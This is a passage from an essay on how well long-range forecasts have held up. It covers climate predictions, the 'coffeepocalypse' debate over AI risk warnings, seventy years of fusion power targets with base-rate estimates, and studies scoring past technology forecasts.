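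About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists. But forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that media coverage that appears biased against science may actually be biased against uncertainty. Either way, the best-known missed dates are a poor sample of what climate scientists predicted.

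Rode notes that a truly apocalyptic forecast can only be seen to fail, since nobody would be around to record a success. A collapse of ecosystems would leave witnesses, however, so a long run of misses does count against the people who predicted one. Rode's examples are the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who described his predictions as nearly certain, and Prince Charles, who replaced expired deadlines with new ones. Prince Charles's warnings described what would happen if people did not act, so defenders could argue about whether people had acted, but the forecasters' confidence is much harder to excuse.

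These failures are weak evidence about the physics of warming. Fischbeck thinks the mistake is often in the step from a climate event to its consequences. Sea level can rise as predicted without a catastrophic flood, for example, because people build defenses or move. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) reported that models published since the 1970s had projected warming "remarkably well", after correction for small errors in their assumed forcings (outside influences such as greenhouse gases). Schmidt co-wrote the study he was reporting, but it compared the projections with temperatures that anyone can check. Someone who stopped believing the models when Ehrlich's dates passed would have rejected good forecasts because of bad ones from a different source.

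Rode and Fischbeck worry that the public will do that. The Bath post ends with a promise to remember the study the next time a "gloomy doomster" tries to scare people. Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how far to trust them before the dates of the big predictions arrive.

### Coffee and other false alarms

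Some people go further and use false alarms about one thing to dismiss a warning about another. In 2024 Alexander discussed what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. People who make it reason that fears about AI are mistaken because people once feared coffee would have terrible effects and it turned out to be fine. He found it hard to understand why intelligent people thought this was convincing, and considered several explanations.

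The coffee story may only be meant to show that alarms can be false, which hardly anybody denies. One example refutes only someone who claims complete certainty. Alexander admitted he had liked an argument of the same form from the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

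The story may be meant to remind us of many other false alarms. If so, we also have to count the dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, and nobody has shown which list is longer. We also learn almost nothing from a false alarm that someone went looking for, because we already knew there were some. An example drawn at random from all past alarms would tell us a little more.

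Readers offered better versions of the argument. One is that most dire warnings about new technologies have been wrong, so we should start by assuming that the next one probably is too. This is an ordinary use of a reference class, and I think it is the most reasonable reply.

It still requires someone to count the warnings that came true, and it gives only a prior, which evidence about the particular technology can change.

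Another reply is that the coffee story is about prediction in general, so if clever people are bad at foreseeing the future, disasters that nobody foresaw support the argument instead of refuting it. That is fair, but it also discredits clever people who say that everything will be fine. If we ignore both groups, we return to the estimate we had before hearing them, which need not be low.

Others defended the argument as a rule of thumb for people who can't judge the details. A layperson who finds the cases for and against danger equally persuasive may reasonably fall back on the fact that the world hasn't ended yet. This works better for deciding whom to believe than for estimating a risk that changes over time. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and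 is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The earlier doses showed that those amounts were safe for this patient, but the risk rises with the dose. Alexander thinks that warnings about increasingly powerful AI are similar. A critic could accept his reasoning about the drug and still dispute whether, or how quickly, the danger from AI rises.

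False alarms are also a normal part of any good warning system. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, and most such alarms will be false. But a long run of false alarms should make us suspect that the stated risk was too high. If somebody gives 20 independent warnings, each with a stated risk of 5%, and that risk is correct, there is a 36% chance that no disaster happens. After 60 warnings, the chance is below 5%.

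Judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened overrates those who often predict disasters. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* warns that correctly predicting an extreme event does not necessarily make someone a better forecaster. Someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, but looking only at the year of the crash ignores all the false alarms.

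## Fusion power: seventy years of predictions

Governments began funding fusion research in the early 1950s, and scientists, officials and companies have been predicting dates for a power plant ever since. Most of those dates have passed without a power plant. But some depended on funding that never came, and researchers did reach one famous goal about ten years late.

### Promises from the 1950s to the 1990s

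Fusion's earliest embarrassments were false claims of success rather than failed predictions. In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his country had already produced controlled fusion. The results proved fraudulent, and he cancelled the program a year later. In 1958 the director of ZETA, a British fusion machine, was 90% certain that it had achieved fusion, but the project had to retract the claim. Fumento (2017) recounts both episodes in *State of the Union*, a history of fusion's false starts.

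Many of the oldest promises are too vague to check. Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that his listeners' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Long Now, a foundation that hosts long-term bets, includes this prediction in its history of hopes for fusion, but Strauss's sentence mentions neither fusion nor a year. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report's forecast of about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. If the forecast was for fusion and not ordinary nuclear power, it was entirely wrong, because Europe had no fusion plants by 1980.

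Later promises are easier to check. Richard Post's 1971 chart showed fusion supplying the grid by 1990. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) quotes a book's prediction of full commercial use by about 2000. In 1980 President Carter signed a law that set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant, the last step before commercial plants, at the turn of the century.

Ten years later, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) sent the US energy secretary a plan for at least one demonstration plant by 2025. The official target was now 25 years later than it had been a decade before, a slip rate of 2.5 years per year. In 1995 a panel of presidential science advisers endorsed the same date, with commercial plants to follow by about 2040. According to a summary from the American Institute of Physics, the panel called these goals reasonable if the necessary funds were available. There was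 still no demonstration plant at the end of 2025.

### The 1976 plan

From the start, the dates in the most detailed official forecast depended on funding. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), described five ways to run the program, called Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts.

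| Logic | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Perhaps never | – | – |
| II: moderate expansion | Early 21st century (costs run to 2005) | $16.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s (costs run to 1993) | $14.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

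Going slowly would not have saved money, because every extra year of research had its own running costs. Only the crash program would have cost much more in total.

The dates also depended on the physics. ERDA planned to review the leading design in 1979. Even under Logic III, good results would have brought the reactor forward to 1995 and poor ones would have delayed it to 2005. Under Logic I, a practical fusion system "might never be built". Popular versions of the plan shorten this to "fusion never".

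The planners had some reason to expect generous budgets. US fusion funding had grown from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. But funding fell quickly after 1982. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* puts it at an average of $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982 and $300 million to $400 million a year from 2000 to 2012, evidently adjusted for inflation. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) restates the plan's low-effort version as $3 billion a year for 26 years. On these figures, the United States spent at about a third of that rate from 1975 to 1982 and little more than a tenth of it from 2000 to 2012.

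### Was fusion only "dollars away"?

Defenders of fusion research say that fusion has always seemed 30 years away because nobody paid for the work it required. This is a fair defense of the 1976 plan. ERDA projected a reactor in 1998 if it received a particular budget, which it never did, so 1998 is not a missed prediction.

Disappointment with fusion cannot explain most of the cuts either. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* shows that the whole federal budget for energy technology fell from about $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998, in 2020 dollars.

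But a good excuse for missing a date is not evidence that the plan would have worked. Because nobody spent the money, we would expect to have no fusion plant today whether ERDA was right about the cost or far too optimistic. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a plant therefore doesn't change the odds between those two hypotheses.

Some supporters make the claim even harder to test, because no failure can count against them if they can raise the necessary budget after the fact. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* argues that fusion would probably have taken off by the turn of the century if it had received at least $30 billion a year since 1980. That is more than three times the $9 billion a year that *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* gives for ERDA's maximum effort.

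Projects with large budgets are a better test, and they also ran late. Fumento reports that the estimated cost of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, had quadrupled to 20 billion euros by 2017. Over the same period, the date for full fusion operation moved from 2023 to 2035. Wurzel and Hsu now list it as 2039. The National Ignition Facility cost at least four times its original estimate and still took a decade longer than planned. These delays are hard to blame on a lack of funds alone, though neither project tests what more money might have achieved by paying for several machines at once.

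If fusion power takes a certain amount of money to develop, the amount still needed should fall as people spend it. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* restates ERDA's plan at three levels of effort, with total costs between $63 billion and $99 billion. Fusion companies now estimate that they need more than $77 billion in further investment to reach commercialization, according to the Kleinman Center's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*. The estimated cost of finishing therefore looks about the same after fifty years of spending. The comparison is rough, because the newer figure covers dozens of companies whose designs differ and whose goals go beyond a single demonstration reactor.

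The underfunding excuse will become easier to test. Private funding grew from $60 million in 2001–2005 to $1.5 billion in 2016–2020 and $9.8 billion in 2021–2025. The last figure is about $2 billion a year, much closer to the annual spending in ERDA's slower paths than US public funding has been for decades.

Even if the defenders are right, a date that depends on a budget is not much use without a forecast of that budget. The 1995 panel endorsed 2025 when the official plan had annual spending rising from $366 million to $860 million, although budgets had been falling for more than a decade. That history should have lowered anyone's confidence in the date, whatever they thought of the physics.

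### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility is unusual because its main promise eventually came true. Its managers originally expected to open it in 2003 for $1 billion, but it opened in 2009 and cost at least $4 billion. The managers aimed to achieve ignition in 2010 and then in 2012. In 2013 a record shot released 14 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 1% of the 1,800 kilojoules the lasers delivered. By 2016 the US Department of Energy was saying the question was "if" the facility could reach ignition in its current form, "not when".

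The National Ignition Facility passed breakeven in December 2022, twelve years after its first target date. By April 2025 it was releasing about 500 times as much fusion energy per unit of laser energy as in 2013.

The pessimists were wrong too. Fumento notes that Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had worked on fusion at the same laboratory, published a paper in 1995 predicting that ignition would not occur. His prediction looked right for 27 years, but a fair list of failed fusion predictions has to include it.

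Two optimistic predictions from 2010 missed by very different margins. Danny Hillis, a founder of the Long Now Foundation, predicted that by the end of 2020 an experiment would produce more usable energy from fusion than it took to ignite the fuel. The foundation judged his date two years too early. Ed Moses, director of the National Ignition Facility, said its approach could produce "clean fusion power this decade". That required a working power source, not just a successful experiment, and nobody has built one yet.

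### Is the joke wrong?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi collected 45 texts from 1986 to 2022 that said how long fusion would take for *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023). They conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is "proven wrong, technically speaking". By their figures, the predicted wait was 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023.

We can convert these waits into arrival dates:

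| Year | Time-to-go | Implied arrival | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 | – |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 | 0 |

Over the full thirty years, the expected date slipped by more than 28 years, almost the one year per year that the joke implies. In the last decade, though, the date did not move at all, which would be very good news if the numbers were reliable.

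The four waits rest on very little data. They match a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to forecasts for a demonstration plant, and are not averages of what people said in those years. Their list has no forecast for a demonstration plant made between 1989 and 2000, so the figure for 1993 depends heavily on a single remark from 1989 that fusion was "10 or 20 years away".

About a dozen of the quotations are versions of the joke. Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who repeated it agreed with it, so they counted a 2011 book intended "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as a forecast of 50 years. The joke's figure is 50 years in quotations from 1996 to 2011, 40 years in 2014 and 2015, and 30 years from 2018, so some of the apparent progress comes from changes in the joke.

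They also fitted straight lines to the forecasts. According to their regression table, the predicted time remaining fell by 0.25 years per calendar year for demonstration plants and by 0.43 for commercial plants. Their text swaps the two slopes in one sentence, but refitting the commercial line to their quotations supports the table. Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17), so chance could easily have produced either one. Without the jokes, the commercial decline steepens to about 0.6 years per year, but only 15 forecasts remain and the trend is still not significant.

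Even if the lines are right, a slope of −0.25 means the arrival date slips by 0.75 years every year. At that rate, a demonstration plant that seems 17.8 years away would take 71 years. With a slope of −0.43, the date slips by 0.57 years every year, so progress is faster but still far behind schedule.

The curves fit better than the straight lines, and both are statistically significant. They show that expected waits grew until the early 2000s and then shrank. Takeda and colleagues connect the shrinking waits with experimental successes and the arrival of private companies. But several of their latest quotations report the companies' own targets, so the shorter waits may partly reflect a change in who was making the predictions.

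### Was the reactor always as far away as the program was old?

Turchi called fusion a "self-similar problem, where the only time scale is the elapsed time". The forecasts he remembered match the medians of the time-invariant rule.

His memory agrees surprisingly well with the official documents if we count from 1952:

| Year | Forecast | Age of the program | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Post: commercial-scale supply by 1990 | 19 years | 19 years |
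| 1976 | ERDA, Logic III: demonstration reactor in 1998 | 24 years | 22 years |
| 1980 | US law: demonstration plant around 2000 | 28 years | 20 years |
| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee: demonstration plant by 2025 | 38 years | 35 years |
| 1995 | Presidential advisers: commercial plants by about 2040 | 43 years | 45 years |

The match is less close if we use the 1995 panel's date for a demonstration plant, which was only 30 years away. The planners also did not base their dates on the program's age. ERDA, for example, added up how long each of the machines it thought it needed would take.

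Private companies then promised much shorter waits. In 2014, Lockheed Martin said it would have a small prototype power plant in five years and a commercial application within ten. The company now called TAE promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Helion predicted that it would reach scientific breakeven by 2017. The deadlines for all three promises, which Manheimer (2024) collected in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, have passed. Manheimer expects all the private companies to fail.

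Turchi also suggests why people don't make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion. Its engineers could build and test devices often, so they could measure progress by something other than the years that had passed. Fusion machines may be too large and expensive to build and test that often, although he thinks smaller designs could help.

### What the rules say about fusion

If we count every year from 1952 to 2026 as a failure to build a fusion power plant, we have 75 failures. Here are the results with one virtual success and three different first-trial probabilities:

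| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 10 years | Chance in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.3% | 12% | 28% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7% | 19% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 7% |

The time-invariant rule gives almost the same answers as Laplace's, with an even chance of a plant by 2101, a median wait of 75 years. *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, a 2026 overview with a chart of past predictions, dismisses forecasts of more than 60 years as "shot-in-the-dark" projections. That would rule out the 75-year median, but a five-year forecast can be just as much of a guess.

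We can check the starting odds against scientific breakeven, which was achieved in 2022 after 70 years without success, counting from 1952. Under Laplace's rule, that exact history had a probability of about 0.02%, mainly because the rule makes a much earlier success likely. The probability was 0.22% with starting odds of 1/300 and 0.34% with 1/50. Both lower values therefore made the history more than ten times as likely as Laplace's rule did, but the history is only weak evidence for choosing between them. A commercial plant is harder than breakeven, which is a reason to lean towards 1/300.

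Counting research effort instead of years could raise or lower the forecast. If fusion budgets had always been flat and stayed flat, the next ten years would add only about 13% to all the fusion research ever done, as much as a typical field adds in three years. With 75 past failures and starting odds of 1/300, the chance of a plant within ten years would drop from 2.6% to 0.8%. If new investment doubled the total effort in those ten years, the chance would rise to about 4%.

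All these estimates ignore what has happened in the laboratory, where researchers have measured their progress for decades.

### Where the progress stalled

To produce useful energy, fusion fuel has to be hot enough, dense enough, and able to hold its heat for long enough. The *Lawson criteria* give how much of each is needed for a given energy gain. Researchers often multiply the three quantities to get the *triple product*, a single number for comparing machines. But Wurzel and Hsu warn that extra density or time cannot make up for fuel that is too cold, so the triple product is an imperfect summary.

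The best-studied machine is the *tokamak*, which holds hot fuel in a ring with magnetic fields. In the data that Wurzel and Hsu compiled, the T-3 tokamak had a triple product of 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969, in the field's usual units. Princeton's TFTR reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in February 1995, about 40,000 times as much. On average, the triple product doubled roughly every 20 months over those 26 years.

No tokamak has beaten that record. The best energy gain in a tokamak is almost as old. In 1997 the European machine JET released about two thirds as much fusion energy as it took in. Its experiments in 2021 and 2023 reached gains of only 0.33 and 0.37, but they were designed for longer runs and set records for total fusion energy.

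ITER's projected triple product is about nine times the 1995 record. If tokamaks had kept improving at their earlier pace, they would have reached that value by about 2000, nearly four decades before ITER's current target date.

Forecasters at the time could easily have missed the coming stall. In 1995, the year of the record that still stands, the presidential panel pointed out that fusion power had increased 100-million-fold in 20 years and said that only "a rather modest further extension of this progress" would bring ignition within range. Extrapolating from measured progress is usually better than counting years of failure, but here the next step needed a much larger machine. We can't tell from the stall whether the main problem was a lack of money for that machine or the difficulty of building it.

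Laser fusion advanced in the meantime, but the National Ignition Facility's gain of 4.13 is far below the 100 or so that a practical laser plant probably needs.

*Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), a summary of a talk by Wurzel, says that newer and cheaper private designs have overtaken the early tokamaks. The private designs remain far behind the later tokamaks. TAE had promised a commercial reactor by 2020, but its best triple product in the data, from 2021, is about 1/3,400 of the 1995 record. Zap Energy, another private company, reached about 1/650 of the record in 2022.

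### The position in October 2026

The next important test is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026) reports that SPARC is nearly complete and that the company will switch it on in 2027. The company expects to connect its first power plant, in Virginia, to the grid in the early 2030s. The plant should deliver about 400 megawatts, according to International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems*.

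SPARC's date of 2027, which Wurzel and Hsu took from a company announcement in 2024, has not slipped in about two years. But the company aims to switch the machine on and reach breakeven in the same year. The National Ignition Facility reached breakeven 13 years after it opened. That comparison is harsh, because SPARC uses a better-understood method, but it is the only completed case we have.

Helion still aims to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028. In August 2026, Shankland counted only the National Ignition Facility as having passed breakeven, so Helion is more than eight years late on its earlier target and has about two years left to meet that much harder 2028 target.

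Another company, Pacific Fusion, broke ground in New Mexico in August 2026 on a machine that it hopes will achieve "net facility gain" by 2030. This means releasing more fusion energy than the machine stored at the start, which nobody has yet done. This test is stricter than breakeven, but a machine could pass it without generating electricity.

*Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026) cites the latest survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, in which well over half of the responding companies believed that fusion would reach the grid and become commercially viable within 15 years. For the same period, Laplace's rule gives a 16% chance of a plant, and starting odds of 1/300 give 4%. The companies know about magnets, experiments and investment that the rules leave out, but their founders are also a self-selected group of optimists.

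Forecasters have good reasons to go above the rules' estimates, since fusion has reached breakeven and private investors are paying for new machines. How far above should depend mostly on SPARC's results. If it reaches breakeven by 2028, a plant in the 2030s will look much more plausible. If it is still short of breakeven in 2030, the company will almost certainly miss its date for the Virginia plant, and we will know that years in advance.

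## Other long-promised technologies, including those that arrived

Fusion often appears on lists of technologies that people have promised for decades and still don't have. Technologies that succeed, as electric rocket propulsion did, drop off these lists, so the lists would look hopeless even if most long-promised technologies eventually arrived.

A fair reference class has to include every technology that people were promising at some past date, whether or not it later arrived. We fix the list at that date and track what happened to every technology on it.

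### An invented cohort

Suppose that in 1960 experts promised 100 technologies, each within 20 years, and that this is what happened:

| Period | Missing at the start | Arrived during the period | Share that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1980–2000 | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| 2000–2020 | 55 | 15 | 27% |

A long-promised technology that was still missing in 2000 had a 27% chance of arriving within the next 20 years. That is a much better starting point for a forecast made in 2020 than the apparent success rate of zero among technologies that people had awaited since 1960 and that were still missing in 2020. All 40 of those missed their dates, but the rate is zero only because the list leaves out the technologies that arrived.

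The experts were bad at dates, since 80 of their 100 promises failed. Yet half of those 80 technologies had arrived by 2020.

A list of only successes misleads in the other direction, by making the typical wait look too short. If arrivals were spread evenly within each period, half of the 60 successes had arrived by 1988, a median wait of 28 years. The median wait for the whole cohort was 47 years.

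The five cases below have mixed outcomes, but all are famous, so they aren't a fair reference class either. They do show how much outcomes can vary after a technology misses its predicted date.

### Two vaccines promised in 1984

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began in 1987, so she was only about a year out, though people often remember her as promising a finished vaccine. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing a vaccine within ten years, which was a much clearer miss. A trial in Thailand reported 31% protection in 2009, but several later trials failed, and there is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

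Also in 1984, the US Agency for International Development said that a malaria vaccine should be ready for use within five years. The World Health Organization recommended the first one for wide use 37 years later, in October 2021, and that vaccine prevented only about a third of cases in its main trial.

By 2010, malaria and HIV vaccines had each been promised for 26 years, so the time-invariant rule would have given each a 30% chance of arriving by 2021. Biology was a better guide. Hardly anyone's immune system ever clears HIV, but people who survive repeated bouts of malaria build up partial immunity. An early version of the malaria vaccine had also protected six of seven volunteers in an experiment published in 1997.

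Researchers have found another way to prevent HIV infection. In 2025 US regulators approved lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year, after a trial in which none of the more than 2,000 women who received it became infected. The vaccine forecasts still failed, but people who cared mainly about preventing infection needed a forecast that covered any method of prevention, not just vaccines.

### Transplants from pigs

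Surgeons transplanted chimpanzee kidneys into people in the 1960s, and one patient lived for nine months. Progress afterwards was so slow that the heart surgeon Norman Shumway reportedly joked that animal organs were the future of transplantation and always would be.

In September 1995 the British company Imutran said it hoped to start transplanting hearts from genetically modified pigs into patients in 1996. Regulators withheld approval, and in 1997 researchers showed that viruses carried in pig DNA could infect human cells. The first patient received a genetically modified pig heart in January 2022, about 26 years after the announcement, and lived for two months. In 2025 a man in New Hampshire lived with a pig kidney for 271 days before surgeons removed it, and the first formal trials began that year.

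Whether pig organ transplants have arrived depends on what was promised. Surgeons have now done what Imutran hoped to do in 1996, but pig kidney transplants are still not a routine treatment.

### Driverless cars

General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair in New York depicted the highways of 1960 with automatically controlled cars. In 2004 the US military's research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles on a course of more than 140. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of success in both races would have been badly wrong, because the teams had improved their vehicles in between.

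The modern promises came soon afterwards. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021, and later shut down the effort. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but neither happened.

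Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several cities. But no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could, in any weather. Because the technology arrived one city at a time, the promise can be counted as three years late or as still unfulfilled, depending on how much of it had to arrive.

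### Cultured meat

Winston Churchill wrote in 1931 that within fifty years people would stop growing a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing, and would grow the parts separately. Mark Post, a Dutch scientist, served the first hamburger made from cultured cells in 2013, and Singapore allowed the first commercial sale, of chicken, in December 2020, 89 years after Churchill's prediction.

Cultured meat companies were much less accurate than Churchill, although they had far more information. A dataset compiled in 2021 contains 273 public predictions about cultured meat, mostly from these companies. Of the 84 that had come due, 75 were wrong. Another 40 were due by the end of that year and looked likely to fail too.

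These misses discredit the companies' dates, but they don't show that cultured meat is impossible, since people had already eaten it. No one has yet proven that they can make it cheaply and in large quantities. The United States approved cultured chicken from two companies in 2023, but cultured meat is still expensive and sold in tiny quantities, and several governments have banned its sale.

### Quantum computers

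A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and could solve some problems far faster than any ordinary machine. In the early 2000s, a roadmap written for a US intelligence research agency set a goal of about 50 qubits with working error correction by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit processor in 2017. In 2024, about 12 years after the roadmap's target date, Google showed that adding qubits to an error-corrected unit could make it more reliable.

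The most famous use for quantum computers is breaking RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Nobody has yet done this at the key lengths that people rely on. In 2015 the mathematician Michele Mosca gave a one in seven chance that somebody would break a standard version by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. The first date has nearly passed, but this hardly counts against his forecast, because he gave a six in seven chance that it wouldn't happen by then. Someone who started out evenly split between Mosca's forecast and the view that it couldn't happen by 2026 should still give his forecast a 46% chance of being the better one.

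The estimated number of qubits needed to break this encryption has also fallen. In 2019 researchers put it at 20 million, and in 2025 one of them cut the estimate to less than a million. A forecaster who only counted the years of failure would have missed this change.

No single correction would have fixed the dates in these cases. Reaching 50 qubits took about 15 years instead of the roadmap's ten. Churchill's estimate was too short by a factor of 1.8, the malaria estimate by a factor of more than 7, and Imutran's by a factor of about 26.

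### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, futurists at the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list is close to a fair class because it was fixed before the outcomes were known, so later researchers could check every item.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges from a range of scientific fields grade the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the grades ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

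About 45% passed. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes did best, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but thinks they probably expected that share of the innovations to happen. They also gave a second list of "less likely" possibilities, with odds as high as five to one in favor, or 83%. If they considered that less likely, they must have been very confident about the first list, and 45% is a poor result. But Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 for their probabilities, so we can't tell how hard these forecasts were.

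About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggests that the computer forecasts did well because steady improvements and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), also found that fewer than half of the predictions by Americans that it checked had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else, even in their own specialty.

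### How much the hit rate depends on the scoring

Other researchers have scored forecasts from many sources. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length of the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast had to be right to within six years. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the Bryce Space and Technology study for Open Philanthropy, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more.

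*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) was more lenient about timing. It took predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each predicted technology existed anywhere in the world. A fully tested prototype was enough, no matter how early it had appeared, and partly correct predictions got partial credit.

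| Study | Sample | Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | Judged good and achieved by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts of 10 years or more | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 predictions about military technology | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

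The 76% doesn't mean that military forecasters are twice as good as others, because Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to judge and included some correct predictions that a weapon would not exist. But they also made the test harder by rewriting hedged statements as flat predictions. Like Albright, they found a gap between fields, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects.

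The choice of documents seems to affect measured accuracy as much as the scoring rule does. Fye and colleagues and Mullins worked for the same firm and scored forecasts in the same way, but Fye and colleagues found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts were accurate, while Mullins found 37%. Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents for Mullins's study, partly for their analytical rigor. Fye and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower for forecasts further ahead, but in Mullins's study forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten.

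Mullins estimates that random guesses would have scored 21%. The study concludes that every forecasting method beat this, but expert opinion scored 17%, and the study's test could show only that no method was significantly worse than guessing. The expert forecasts all came from one 1964 document, so they are a weak basis for judging experts in general.

A forecaster can also get a high score by being cautious. Luu, a programmer who scored the records of well-known futurists, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that the few studies of large collections of forecasts, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, share many limitations. Their hit rates are too imprecise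 to use as base rates for AGI or fusion without a wide margin of error.

### Whether forecasts err early or late

Fye and colleagues found the same even split between early and late errors as Mullins did. This seems to conflict with the record of fusion and cultured meat. Part of the explanation is that they could measure a forecast's error in years only if the event had happened, which leaves out forecasts of events that still haven't.

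Mullins's main analysis covered 423 predicted events on every subject from population to technology, and only 236 of them had happened. The comparison of early and late arrivals uses only those 236. The other 187 had no measured error, although a technology that has not arrived by its predicted date is already late.

Of the 58 expert forecasts from 1964 in the analysis, 19 had come true, on average about six years sooner than predicted. Judged by those 19 alone, the experts were too pessimistic. But the other 39 hadn't come true after half a century, so the experts were also far too optimistic about what would happen.

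This also conflicts with Fye and colleagues' conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In the later study, about a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends.

Of the 271 forecasts that failed in the main analysis, 84 described events that did happen, but earlier or later than the allowed window. Kott and Perconti checked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so their data provide no further evidence on timing.

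### Eleven achieved goals

Davidson's list of 11 achieved goals, with its median of 75 years, leaves out failures, as does the list of 60 successes in the invented cohort. About half of the 11 goals took 75 years or less. If there were also 11 equally serious goals that nobody has reached, only about a quarter of the combined 22 would have been achieved within 75 years. With 33 unreached goals, the share would be about an eighth.

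Davidson's conservative starting odds of 1/300, which allow for goals that were never reached, give a 20% chance of success within 75 years. Adding about 16 such goals to the 11 successes would give the same result. Nobody has counted how many such goals there are, and counting them would be hard because people write fewer histories of fields that failed.

### Do old problems become less likely to fall?

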